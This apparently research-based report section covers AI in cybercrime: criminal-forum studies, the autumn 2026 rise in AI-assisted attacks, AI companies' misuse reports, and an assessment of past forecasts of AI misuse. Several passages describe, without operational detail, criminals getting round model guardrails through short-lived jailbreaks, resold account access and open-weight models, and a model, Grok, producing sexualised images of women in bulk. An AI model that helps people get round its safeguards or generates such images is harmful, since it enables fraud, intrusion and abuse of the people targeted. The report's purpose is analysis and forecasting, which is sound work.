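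## AI in cybercrime: forum studies and attack counts

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because it posted them in public, but fraudsters and hackers hide their work, and their victims can seldom tell whether AI was used. Researchers have therefore turned to the online forums where criminals trade tools, ask for help and argue. Three studies of such forums, with data that end between July 2025 and July 2026, found much discussion of AI but little sign that it had transformed hacking. In the autumn of 2026, government agencies reported a sharp rise in attacks carried out with AI. Forecasters have to decide whether the forum studies missed the change or their data ended before it happened.

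### Curiosity and doubt in 2025

Dupont and colleagues worked with a security company that collects posts from criminal forums. They asked the company's AI search tool how people discussed AI and its malicious uses, and it returned 12,707 threads from the first seven months of 2025. After reviewing a summary of each thread, they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. Some of the forums welcome beginners, while others admit members only by invitation or after vetting. The researchers left out threads about AI pornography, so the study covers fraud and hacking but not nudify tools.

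About 24% of the coded passages dealt with misusing ordinary commercial AI products, 23% with AI tools built and sold for crime, and 18% with doubts and worries. Many forum members thought AI wrote unreliable code. Some warned that the big AI companies cooperated with the police, or that a criminal AI service might be a trap or might steal from its own customers. Members named 27 AI products made for crime, but 21 of these came up only once or twice. Members saw more promise in AI for fraud than for writing malicious software.

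Some of the doubters were skilled. The researchers judged that 32% of the threads showed mastery of AI systems, while 40% showed no technical knowledge beyond ordinary chatbot use.

Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", confined to a small core of innovators. They may well be right, but their data show what people who discussed AI thought of it and cannot place AI on an adoption curve. The 1,661 people in the study include enthusiasts, sceptics and an unknown number of undercover analysts, and nobody knows how many active criminals there were in total.

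They also argue that researchers who apply Rogers's framework to crime need to add "change retardants", their term for things that slow adoption among criminals, including rumours, fear of arrest and well-publicised failures. Rogers looked for things that speed adoption, such as respected people who recommend a product.

### A much larger sample

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes two imagined futures for cybercrime. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents run most of a criminal business, so one person could buy the equivalent of a gang. In "vibercrime", coding assistants help skilled criminals work faster and perhaps let some unskilled people take part, but the business changes little.

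To see which was closer to the truth, they searched a Cambridge University database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels for AI-related words. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Software grouped the threads by topic. Two researchers then analysed 3,203 of them closely, and one of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

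Most of the practical use was in businesses that make many small profits. People used AI to fill websites with text to earn advertising revenue, run fake social media accounts, and keep up romantic conversations with fraud victims. These businesses had relied on automation for years, so AI fitted in easily. They still needed a lot of human labour, because people had to edit the text and release it slowly enough to escape the platforms' checks.

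AI also made some of these businesses less profitable. Website owners complained that people were asking chatbots instead of using search engines, and that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Romance fraudsters thought that some potential victims now preferred talking to chatbots and that others had become more suspicious. Each new spammer lowers the return for the rest, so a forecaster who extended the early growth of AI-written spam would have missed the fall in profits.

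AI saved time for people who already knew how to program. They used it for routine tasks, much as they had used search engines and reference pages. Novices gained little, because they could not tell which part of the code had failed or what to ask for next. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new security flaw, and no serious malware for sale with AI built in.

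One reason is that most cybercriminals buy or copy scripts that already work, so having to write code seldom held them back. Newcomers also come to these forums because they want to belong to a group of hackers, and a chatbot that explains hacking cannot give them that.

Hughes and colleagues argue partly from a lack of evidence. They reason that if AI were helping criminals greatly, people would be selling tools and circulating guides, as they did with earlier innovations. This is a good inference about products that criminals sell to strangers. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker for a group that builds something for its own use and has good reason to keep quiet.

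The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 threads for the update. From January 2026, forum members took up AI coding tools in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Few seem to have grown rich from it. Prices for software work fell, freelance jobs became scarce, and people announced finished projects they could not sell. People mostly used AI agents for tedious administration and fake accounts. The researchers still found no evidence of major disruption to hacking by mid-2026.

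The first sample contains about 2,600 threads a month, and the extension added about 11,000 a month. Talk about AI may have surged in early 2026, or the second search may have covered newly collected forums or older threads. The search words also included "model" and "prompt", which have other meanings, so some threads may not be about AI. Hughes and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference.

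They also tested whether an AI model could find forum threads about coding with AI and sort them by type. About 80% of the threads it picked were relevant, but it almost always got the type wrong. Its count of 106 threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier was therefore mostly mistakes. Its picks also gave a misleading picture of the forums because they overrepresented the subject the researchers had asked about. Dupont and colleagues also used an AI search to find threads, so their sample may have a similar bias, although their search for malicious uses still turned up plenty of doubt.

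### Guardrails and the cost of scale

Hughes and colleagues concluded that guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, were slowing the growth of criminal use. This finding is more persuasive because they are sharply critical of the AI industry. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways round the guardrails of commercial models were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to open-weight models, which developers cannot update once people have downloaded them. At the time, these models were slower, produced worse results and needed expensive hardware.

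Short-lived methods of bypassing guardrails hinder a criminal business more than an individual. Someone who wants help with one fraudulent letter needs a method to work only once. A criminal service that depends on a commercial model every day would need about 50 new methods a year if each lasted a week, and it would lose customers at every interruption. Guardrails that often fail can therefore still prevent large-scale use.

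In 2023 a forum member was selling AI-made fake nudes at $1 each, or 90 for $75. Customers would not have paid if they could easily have made the pictures themselves, so the price is a rough measure of how hard they were to make. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices to see how well guardrails work. Most of that difficulty disappeared when Grok offered a similar service to any user of X.

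People who get past a guardrail have less reason to post than people who are stuck, so forum posts are incomplete evidence. No one has compared similar criminals using models with and without guardrails. The finding also depends on unguarded models being clearly worse than guarded ones, and that difference can shrink.

### Talk of AI along a fraud chain

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a fraud are the first to involve AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on one large dark-web forum. They assigned the communities to six stages of a fraud, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the money, and counted mentions of 32 AI-related terms.

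| Stage of fraud | Posts and comments | AI mentions before ChatGPT | AI mentions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 14 | 668 |
| Stolen data | 102,059 | 6 | 90 |
| Techniques | 171,290 | 58 | 228 |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 5 | 25 |
| Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 0 | 3 |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 0 | 5 |

According to the paper, mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 a month afterwards. The second figure is 1,019 mentions divided by 35 months, but the period from December 2022 to January 2026 is 38 months. Dividing by 38 gives 26.8 a month, which only reduces the rise from 20-fold to 19-fold.

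The change in the forum's activity matters more. Monthly posts and comments ranged from as few as 250 to about 7,500, so part of the rise in mentions could reflect a busier forum. Even if every month after ChatGPT's release had been as busy as the busiest month on record, AI's share of all posts and comments would have risen nearly fourfold. Interest in AI did grow, although 19-fold may overstate the increase.

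Forum members mentioned AI in only 0.3% of everything they wrote. Mentions also don't measure use, since a complaint that a chatbot is useless counts the same as a report that it worked.

Sundriyal and colleagues stress the delay at the end of the chain. The community about attacks on banks first mentioned AI in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the laundering community first mentioned it in February 2025, after 27 months. These dates depend on three and five mentions in all, respectively. Smaller communities also tend to mention any subject later because they write less, and the community about attacks on banks produced only a twenty-sixth as much text as those about fraud techniques.

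To see how easily chance could produce these delays, suppose that each mention was equally likely to fall at any time in the 38 months after ChatGPT's release. The chance that all three mentions about attacks on banks would come after month 18 is then (20/38)³, or about one in seven. The chance that all five about laundering would come after month 27 is (11/38)⁵, or about one in 500, though it rises to about 3% if talk of AI grew steadily from nothing over the period. So the delay for laundering is probably real, at least on this forum, but the delay for attacks on banks could easily be luck.

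If the delay is real, the forum's membership is one possible explanation. Of its 50,761 accounts, 72% took part in only one stage. The communities for tools, stolen data and techniques shared two to three times as many members as expected by chance, while those for forged identities, attacks on banks and laundering shared far fewer with one another than expected. If criminals need to hear about a new method from several people before they trust it, as in a complex contagion, it would spread slowly between groups with so few members in common. The 9% of accounts active in three or more stages wrote almost half of all the content, so they are the most likely to carry new methods between groups.

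### The autumn of 2026

On 24 November 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC announced this in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using software agents that security specialists had built to test their clients' defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial models.

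The agency said that the attacks exploited old weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new ability. The tools instead made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent searches every possible entrance, learns immediately from a failed attempt and costs little to run against many targets. It also creates a lot of conspicuous activity on a network, so defenders can detect it easily, at least for now.

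The agency reported "a marked rise" in incidents but gave no number, so the increase could have been from 20 to 60 or from 200 to 2,000. Forecasters cannot fit a curve to this report, but the agency had information from many sectors and said that organisations in several of them were reporting such incidents.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from under 7 to about 52. The total covers every kind of break-in. Officials and experts suspect AI was involved in many of them, but no one has published a count of those cases. Reports can also rise faster than attacks, because if criminals break into one company that stores data for 100 others, all 100 may have to report it.

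On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). Such a warning establishes that the attacks exist and roughly when they began, but not how often they occur.

Counts of software flaws are more precise but less directly tied to harm. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had entered public records in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

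Although the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws may have doubled along with the total number of flaws. If 1.4% of 100,000 flaws were exploited, that is 1,400, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. The number of attacks could have risen by more or less than this, because a flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it once or against thousands of companies.

Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that the NCSC expected a surge in cyberattacks, but that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Three weeks later the agency dated a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Both statements can be true, because the later one concerned attacks that used familiar weaknesses instead of newly discovered flaws. But the dates suggest that even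 a national agency may need two months or more to recognise a change.

Sundriyal and colleagues cite separate FBI figures for fraud. In 2025, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint on average. The count depends on victims recognising that AI was used and mentioning it.

### What AI companies report about misuse

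AI companies can see what people type into their products, but forum researchers cannot. Google published a report on the misuse of its models in January 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model to select, monitor and attack targets and to steal data.

Researchers disagree about how much weight such reports deserve. Dupont and colleagues praise Anthropic's account as thorough, partly because it describes how the model's invented facts hindered the hackers. Hughes and colleagues are more sceptical, citing a rebuttal that suggested a high failure rate and noting that companies seldom release the underlying data.

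The Anthropic report's description of the hackers' method has held up. According to Hughes and colleagues, the hackers used AI to run ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale and invented nothing. A year later, in November 2026, the NCSC described much the same pattern among many more attackers.

The report is of little use for measuring how common the method was, because it has no denominator. Suppose a company announces that it banned 50 criminal groups in one year and 100 in the next. If its number of customers also doubled, the rate of misuse did not change. If it doubled its team of investigators, the number of criminal groups using its service may not have changed. To interpret the figures, a forecaster would need to know how many accounts the company examined, how it chose them and how many offenders it probably missed.

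Companies also see only their own products. They cannot monitor an open-weight model on a criminal's computer, and a thief using a resold account may look like its legitimate owner. If strong guardrails push offenders towards open models, companies could find fewer cases while total misuse rises.

### Explaining the gap

Much of the apparent conflict between the forum studies and the attack counts comes from their dates. The data of Dupont and colleagues end thirteen months before September 2026, those of Sundriyal and colleagues seven months before, and those of Hughes and colleagues less than two months before. None of the three covers the period of the reported rise, so the autumn figures do not show that their descriptions of earlier months were wrong, though they do show how quickly such descriptions can go out of date.

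Better models may explain why attacks increased. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* says that progress in the most advanced models has changed the risk for every organisation. But the details of the autumn attacks suggest that cost and convenience mattered at least as much. Until 2025, forum members who wanted a model without guardrails had to accept a weaker one. By November 2026, the NCSC was describing the open models that attackers used as cheap and capable, and the software to direct them had already been built by others. Attacks for hire had also grown once customers no longer needed to assemble the tools themselves.

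Skill still matters, however. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes an earlier NCSC warning that AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" made mass exploitation of flaws more likely. Hughes and colleagues also found that AI helped skilled people most. The autumn attacks may therefore come mainly from people who could already hack and can now attack many more targets.

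Better detection could explain part of the increase. If attackers carried out the same number of AI-assisted attacks every month, but defenders recognised 20% of them in August and 60% in November because they had learned what the agents looked like, the count would triple. Defenders may also notice the agents more often than human intruders, because the agents are noisier. Japan's figures are harder to explain by better detection, because they include all unauthorised access, whether or not anyone recognised AI. More diligent reporting could have raised them, but an eightfold rise within about half a year would require a very large change in reporting habits.

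Criminals may also have been using AI where the researchers were not looking. Hughes and colleagues studied mostly open forums and say that members may have moved to private groups and messaging apps. Dupont and colleagues studied only forums, although the company they worked with had collected more than 240 million messages from 87,000 criminal Telegram channels. Still, some of their forums are exclusive ones where experienced criminals gather, and members there also had doubts about AI. Secrecy could explain why a method went unnoticed for a while, but it doesn't easily explain a sudden rise in Japan and Britain in the same season, unless the secret groups also changed what they were doing.

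The attackers may be different people from those on the forums. Hughes and colleagues studied the everyday criminal underground and excluded organised crime groups and governments. Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry*, based on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former cybercriminals in 20 countries, describes a professional industry with specialised firms. A firm with its own programmers has little need to ask strangers for advice. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of the attack agents, so forum users are at most some of the attackers.

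A small number of such attackers could produce a large rise in attacks. If 1,000 hackers each attack five targets a month, they make 5,000 attacks. If ten of them begin to use agents and each attack 200 targets a month, the total rises to 6,950, a 39% increase with 1% uptake. A survey of hackers would find almost no change in agent use, and a researcher reading their forums might find even less if those ten didn't post about it.

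The evidence points to a real increase after July 2026, driven by already capable people using cheap models and ready-made agents. Detection and publicity probably enlarged it, but no one can say by how much, because there is no British baseline or Japanese count of attacks that used AI.

### What forum talk would have told a forecaster

The volume of forum discussion would have been a poor early warning of the rise in attacks. Mentions of AI on the fraud forum jumped after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nearly four years before attacks rose. A forecaster who treated that jump as a leading indicator would probably have predicted a wave of AI-driven hacking for 2023 or 2024. Hughes and colleagues collected a larger number of threads in 2026, closer to the rise in attacks, but the increase could be due to how they collected them.

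Discussion of a practice can also decline as the practice spreads. Posts about automated article writing peaked soon after ChatGPT and then fell steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be a sign of success, because people stop asking how to do something once they know. Sundriyal and colleagues found that in communities dealing with stolen data, where AI was a rare subject, posts about it typically drew eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where AI was a common subject, posts about it drew no more comments than others. Both findings suggest that the amount of forum discussion is a better measure of how new a practice is than of how much it is used.

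Sundriyal and colleagues propose a more specific warning system. They argue that new methods appear first in the communities for tools and techniques, so analysts who watch those communities should learn of the methods before fraudsters use them. They offer the 18 and 27 months as a preliminary estimate of the lead time. That estimate is based on eight mentions, which makes it too uncertain for planning. It also comes from fraud, whereas the autumn rise was in break-ins.

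Reading what members discussed would have helped more than counting posts in anticipating the autumn attacks. In 2025, forum users were already trading stolen or resold access to commercial models and recommending open models for their looser guardrails. They also discussed openly available security-testing software alongside tools made for crime. The NCSC's explanation of the attacks includes all of these features. But the same threads also covered many things that came to little, including most of the 27 criminal AI products, and an analyst in 2025 would have had to pick out the important ones without knowing the outcome.

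The published verdicts were reassuring. Hughes and colleagues summed up their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic", and their data were only weeks old when the rise began. But they also wrote that new criminal markets would probably follow if legitimate companies succeeded in automating whole jobs with AI agents. They had just seen criminals take up AI coding tools at about the same time as software companies did. For a dual-use technology, ordinary business adoption may therefore give better warning than anything criminals write to one another, although it could leave forecasters very little time.

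## Past forecasts of AI misuse and how they turned out

Hughes and colleagues' "don't panic" was one of many published forecasts of AI misuse. Experts have made such forecasts since at least 2018, and several are now old enough to check. A forecaster can be right about the kind of misuse but wrong about its timing or scale, so it helps to score the three separately.

### Can it, how well, and does anyone

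Many forecasts of misuse start from a demonstration that something is possible. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives a way to judge how far such evidence goes. For a given AI system and malicious use, it distinguishes whether the system can be used that way at all (plausibility), how well it performs (performance), and whether people use it that way in practice (observed use).

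A researcher who clones one voice has shown that telephone fraud with cloned voices is plausible. An experiment in which listeners mistake the clone for a relative 60% of the time would be evidence that the cloning program performs well, especially if a human impersonator fooled them only 20% of the time. Neither result shows that fraudsters have adopted the program. Showing that requires finding real fraudulent calls, and the search will miss most of them.

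Goldstein and Sastry do not turn the answers into a probability or a date, but their framework is useful for judging old forecasts because it separates what the forecasters had seen from what they guessed.

### The 2018 warning

Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues (2018) wrote up a 2017 Oxford workshop in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technologies that existed or seemed plausible within five years, a period that ended in February 2023. They expected that, without adequate defences, AI would let more people carry out familiar attacks, at a faster rate and against more targets, and would make some new attacks possible. They also said that their scenarios were not "definitive forecasts", which makes it hard to show that the scenarios were wrong.

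Nearly all of Brundage and colleagues' evidence was about whether AI attacks were plausible and how well the tools performed. For example, researchers at a security company had built a program that wrote tailored tweets, and many people clicked on the links. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62% of respondents had expected AI attacks within twelve months. Nobody could properly check that forecast, because a phishing email (a fraudulent message that appears to come from a trusted sender) looks much the same whether a person or a program wrote it.

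*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) forecast the kinds of fraud and hacking well. It suggested that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language, and by January 2024 the NCSC was reporting that AI could write to victims without the mistakes that used to give phishing away. It predicted that criminals would imitate voices, and Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022) describes a case in which a fake of a company head's voice persuaded an employee to transfer $35 million. It also suggested that AI would make people more willing to do harm by distancing them from their victims. Köbis and colleagues later found that people cheated far more when a machine did the reporting, which is consistent with that prediction.

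Most of the forecast was too early. ChatGPT appeared only three months before its five-year period ended, and the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks came three and a half years after the period ended. The forecast's physical scenarios, such as a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a government minister, have not become a common form of crime.

The largest miss in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was sexual abuse. Deepfake pornography was already spreading on Reddit when the report was being written, but it received one paragraph, mainly as a sign that people would soon be unable to trust video. The report sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and a fake nude of a private person fits none of these well. UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence*, a United Nations information page, puts pornography at 98% of all deepfake videos online and cites a study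 in 11 countries in which at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes.

Brundage and colleagues gave no numbers, so nobody can score their forecasts on scale. Their most useful prediction was that malicious use would grow along with the use of AI across society. They reasoned that using a general technology eventually becomes easier than avoiding it, as happened with electricity. Hughes and colleagues found that criminals took up AI coding tools at about the same time as software companies, which fits this prediction well.

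### Ranking the crimes of the future

In February 2019, researchers at University College London brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government to rank AI-enabled crimes that might appear over the next 15 years. Working in six groups, they placed each crime on a grid four times, once each for the harm it would do, the gain to the criminal, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. The grid had few places at the extremes and many in the middle, so a group could not give every crime an extreme rating.

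The organisers scored each crime by adding achievability to difficulty of stopping, adding harm to gain, and taking the lower of the two sums. A crime therefore ranked high only if it was both feasible and damaging.

Fake audio and video of real people ranked first among the 18 crimes. The other five in the top group were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, attacks on AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

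The ranking has no dates or rates, and the 15-year period it covers runs until 2034, so only the order can be checked, and only provisionally. The high ranking of impersonation and phishing looks right. The ranking of driverless vehicles as weapons looks much too high so far. The participants ranked AI-driven hacking in the middle because they were unsure that criminals could manage it, and that now looks too low.

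Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, sorted incidents from a public database of AI failures and found that 31% of deepfake incidents involved fraud, 23% explicit content and 22% politics. The database probably over-represents cases that make the news, but explicit content is still a large category that the workshop did not rank. The workshop's examples of impersonation were a fake son or daughter asking elderly parents for money, a caller getting into a secure system and a politician misbehaving on video.

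How the participants judged scale may explain the omission. They rated crimes that badly hurt one person lower than crimes that hurt many people at once, and they rated AI-assisted stalking low because each stalker has one victim. They overlooked how many offenders there could be. A fake nude may target only one woman, but users of X got Grok to make about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

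Political fakes have mattered less than both groups of experts feared. Nina Schick, who wrote a 2020 book on deepfakes, gave a likely reason in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*. She said older kinds of political disinformation already worked so well that there was no need to make a deepfake. Experts who judge a new method by what it can do may forget that offenders compare it with the methods they already have.

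### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Britain's NCSC is more exact than either group because its analysts use the government's standard vocabulary, in which each phrase stands for a range of probability. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "a realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and "a remote chance" 5% or less.

The NCSC published the first assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which looked two years ahead, in January 2024. It published the second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025.

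| Judgement | Wording | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *January 2024, for two years* | | |
| AI will raise the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Probably right, but nobody has a count |
| Sophisticated uses will stay with skilled, well-funded attackers | Highly likely | Fits the state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic reported in 2025 |
| AI will add to the ransomware threat | Likely | No reliable measure of AI's share |
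| *May 2025, to 2027* | | |
| More attacks on systems that lack security fixes | Almost certain | The NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks on old weaknesses |
| Criminals will adapt AI models and commercial tools for testing security | Highly likely | Attackers used testers' agents with open models or resold access |
| Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | Still open |

The second assessment described the attacks of autumn 2026 well, sixteen months before they began. It correctly identified the weak point (known flaws that owners had not fixed) and much of the method. It also got the timing right, although its window of more than a year and a half was generous. Nobody can score it on scale, because the NCSC gave no number in either the forecast or the later report. The NCSC also both made the prediction and announced the rise, so the later report is not an independent check on the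 forecast.

That rise began about eight months after the first assessment's two-year forecast period ended, so it doesn't count as a correct forecast. The assessment also overestimated how much AI would help beginners, at least in hacking. It forecast "moderate uplift" in malicious software for people with few skills, but Hughes and colleagues found that novices gained little. It also forecast that capable groups would almost certainly sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. They did, but Dupont and colleagues found that forum members hardly ever mentioned most of the products.

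The agency also set a poor test for its forecast in 2024, writing that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers had used AI effectively. Attacks could increase for many other reasons, such as ransomware becoming more profitable or more companies keeping their records online, so the forecast would have passed this test in almost any year.

Even with clear outcomes, it would be hard to judge how accurate the agency's probabilities are. Suppose it makes ten forecasts at 95% and all ten come true. That would happen about 60% of the time if 95% were the right figure, but also 11% of the time if the right figure were 80%. Telling such probabilities apart reliably takes hundreds of cases, and the NCSC makes a few dozen judgements per assessment, many of which overlap.

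Forecasts can also lose their careful wording when they are publicized. The assessment called it "likely", meaning a probability of 55–75%, that criminals' use of AI would contribute to the ransomware threat, but the NCSC titled its own press release "Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI".

The agency's most honest line may be "Technical surprise is likely," from the introduction to the 2025 assessment. Taken literally, it implies that the other probabilities are a little too confident.

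### Ninety per cent of everything

Some of the most quoted forecasts have no traceable method. One is that 90% of online content will be synthetic (made or altered by AI) by 2026. People usually credit it to Europol, the European Union's police agency, but Europol attributed it to "experts" and cited only Schick's book for it.

Schick's own versions are different. *We need to talk about data*, an undated article by Schick, credited the number to unnamed experts, applied it only to video and acknowledged that it might be "ambitious". In the 2021 interview, Schick applied it to audio and video and called it "a really punchy stat". Riva Media's speaker biography, *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, says the book's prediction was for 2030. O'Reilly's *The Impact of Synthetic Content* later attributed the prediction to Europol itself.

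| Where it appears | What would be synthetic | By when | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schick's article | 90% of online video | Within five to seven years | "Some experts" |
| Interview with Wiblin and Harris | Up to 90% of online audio and video | End of the decade | Experts Schick had talked to |
| Europol | As much as 90% of online content | 2026 | "Experts" |
| O'Reilly | Up to 90% of online content | 2026 | Europol |

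As people repeated the forecast, they widened the material it covered, sometimes moved its date closer, and attributed it to more official sources. The experts remain anonymous. Schick also advises Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, which is a reason for some caution about the number's origin.

No one measures "online content" as a whole, so the 2026 version of the forecast cannot be checked as written. The nearest evidence is about written articles. According to the fact-checking site Lenz, the marketing firm Graphite sampled about 65,000 web articles and classed just over half as AI-generated. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) lists another Graphite study, whose title puts AI level with human writers. If articles are typical of online content, the 90% forecast was too high, but AI's share did grow very substantially, as predicted.

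The number was never a forecast of misuse anyway. Europol itself noted that people make most synthetic media for games or to improve services.

### Eight million deepfakes

The other much-repeated figure is that people shared eight million deepfakes in 2025. *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, a British government case study that the trade press was reporting in early 2025, presented this as a projection, up from 500,000 in 2023. *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, which the government published in February 2026, stated that around eight million "were shared" in 2025. Neither document names a source, and the second gives no indication that anyone had counted the deepfakes in the meantime.

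Fortune (2025) credits the estimate to the security firm DeepStrike, but IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* describes DeepStrike's figure as a projection too. *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025*, from another vendor, Proofly, credits the 500,000 figure to DeepMedia and says eight million is consistent with a doubling every six months. By its own account in *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection* (2023), DeepMedia both makes synthetic video and sells deepfake detection.

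The arithmetic supports Proofly's explanation. Doubling every six months for two years turns 500,000 into exactly eight million, so the figure very probably comes from applying a growth rate to a starting estimate. Fortune's article also gives annual growth of nearly 900%, which cannot be right for the same numbers, because a nearly tenfold rise each year would have given about 50 million by 2025.

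A known rule of thumb was that the number of deepfake videos doubled every six months. Europol cites the security company Sensity, which found 85,047 in December 2020 and reported that growth rate. At that rate, there would have been about 5.4 million by the end of 2023, but another company counted about 95,000 that year. The two companies used different methods, but that could not plausibly explain a 57-fold gap. Either the doubling had stopped or the counts were missing almost all of the videos.

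The definition also changed, because DeepMedia's 500,000 covered only video and voice, while the British government's 2026 page also counts fake images as deepfakes. If images count, eight million may be far too low. At 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, Grok alone would have reached eight million in 40 days. The eight million figure is therefore a poor starting point for a forecast, and the government's 2026 wording shows how a projection can come to be stated as fact without anyone checking it.

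### A system that forecasts every day

Security specialists have a forecasting system whose accuracy has been measured. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, publishes new scores daily for every publicly listed flaw. The scores help companies decide which flaws to fix first, since few can fix them all.

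Jay Jacobs and colleagues (2023) describe the third version in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. It uses 1,477 pieces of information about each flaw, including its age, the maker of the software, the words in its description, whether anyone has published code that exploits it, and how much people discuss it online. The model learns to predict attempts to exploit each flaw, as recorded by sensors that belong to security companies and research groups. It is a large collection of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on data from a later period, which they had not used to train it.

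FIRST has published a comparison of its forecasts of which software flaws attackers will try to exploit with the common rule of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more out of 10 for severity. Of the 139,473 flaws with scores on 1 October 2023, attackers tried to exploit 3,852 over the next 30 days.

| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of these that attackers went for | Share of all attacked flaws covered |
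|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of 7 or more | 80,024 | 4% | 82% |
| EPSS chance of 10% or more | 3,735 | 65% | 63% |

With EPSS, a company would do about a twentieth of the work and still cover nearly two-thirds of the flaws that attackers tried to use. The prediction is far from perfect, but anyone can check it, and the score does not depend on how a reader interprets a phrase.

EPSS works because FIRST gets well over 100,000 outcomes every month, each a yes or no that arrives within 30 days. If attackers change their habits, the errors show up quickly and the modellers can retrain the model. The NCSC has to wait two years for a handful of outcomes, and it has no way to count them. EPSS also has an easier task, because attackers keep using many of the same flaws from one month to the next.

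The system ranks flaws, but it gives little indication of how many attackers there will be or how much damage they will do, which is what most people ask about AI misuse. It counts one attempt the same as a million. Its sensors can miss a careful attack on a single company, and it has no score for a flaw that nobody has published. A similar system for nudify tools would need a set of items to rank, such as thousands of newly released apps, and a sensor that showed within weeks which of them people were abusing. It still would not predict the level at which use stops growing, which early adoption data cannot reveal either.

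### How fast can misuse spread?

Many of these forecasts were too early, and people disagree about whether to expect the same of new ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that AI spreads only as fast as people and institutions adapt, however fast the models improve. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from adopting them, and expect adoption to take decades in many fields because organisations have to change their procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators, particularly where errors are dangerous. Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factories gained little from it until owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around it, which took about forty years.

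The counterargument is that offenders have none of these obligations. A fraudster needs no approval from a legal department and does not care about data protection. Brundage and colleagues observed that organised cybercriminals quickly adopt new technologies, citing the use of Bitcoin for ransom payments. Police officers and other experts at Europol's workshops thought that criminals tended to be early adopters and so were "always one step ahead of law enforcement". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police mostly learn about criminals who adopted a technology successfully.

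Offenders can also use less reliable tools. A bank that lets AI answer its customers has to worry about one bad answer in a hundred, but someone who sends a million fraudulent emails can profit even if very few succeed. A model may therefore be reliable enough for fraud years before it is reliable enough for banking.

But the checks are only part of what slows people down. Suppose a company takes six months to approve an AI tool and another six to learn to use it well. An offender who skips the approval still needs six months to learn the tool, so the head start is only six months. Criminals also face their own delays, such as fear of police traps and the work of moving stolen money.

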